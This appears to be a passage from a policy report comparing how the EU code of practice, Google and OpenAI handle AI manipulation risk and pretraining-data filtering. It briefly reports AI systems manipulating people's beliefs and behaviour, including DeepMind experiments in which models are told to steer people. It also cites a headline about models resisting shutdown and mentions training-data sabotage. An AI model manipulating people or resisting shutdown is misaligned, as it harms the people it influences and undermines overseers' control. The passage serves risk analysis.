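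The code lists "filtering and cleaning training data" first among its examples of safety measures, and illustrates this with data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as misleading records of its own reasoning. The examples apply to all the severe risks, and developers can choose among them. The code does not call for filtering social network data or connect filtering with manipulation in particular.

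The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require safety measures, ask a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, and the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation at the point where a model could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold "exploratory" because research on the subject is new, and recommends only moderate security for such a model's weights, partly because this kind of harm builds up slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

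When Google added manipulation to the framework in 2025, Axios asked what the company was doing about the danger, and a representative pointed to continued tracking and a new set of evaluations (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour. Researchers explicitly instruct some of the AI systems to steer people, but not others, so they can study both how well a model manipulates and how readily it tries.

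The framework's suggested safeguards for dangerous abilities include post-training, monitoring, action against accounts, and user identity checks, but not filtering pretraining data. The list gives examples and doesn't rule out filtering. Google does propose reviewing training data for signs of tampering, but as a security measure against saboteurs.

OpenAI's first framework for severe risks tracked persuasion, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures filters pretraining data.

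In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the risks it lists for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. In Europe, a company that signs the code still has to assess manipulation, whatever its own framework tracks.

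A company could still choose filtering as one of its safeguards under the code. It would then have to show that the filtering is robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. For a model with public weights, that means training the filtered model on social network posts and measuring how soon it matches an unfiltered one at persuading people or guessing facts about them.
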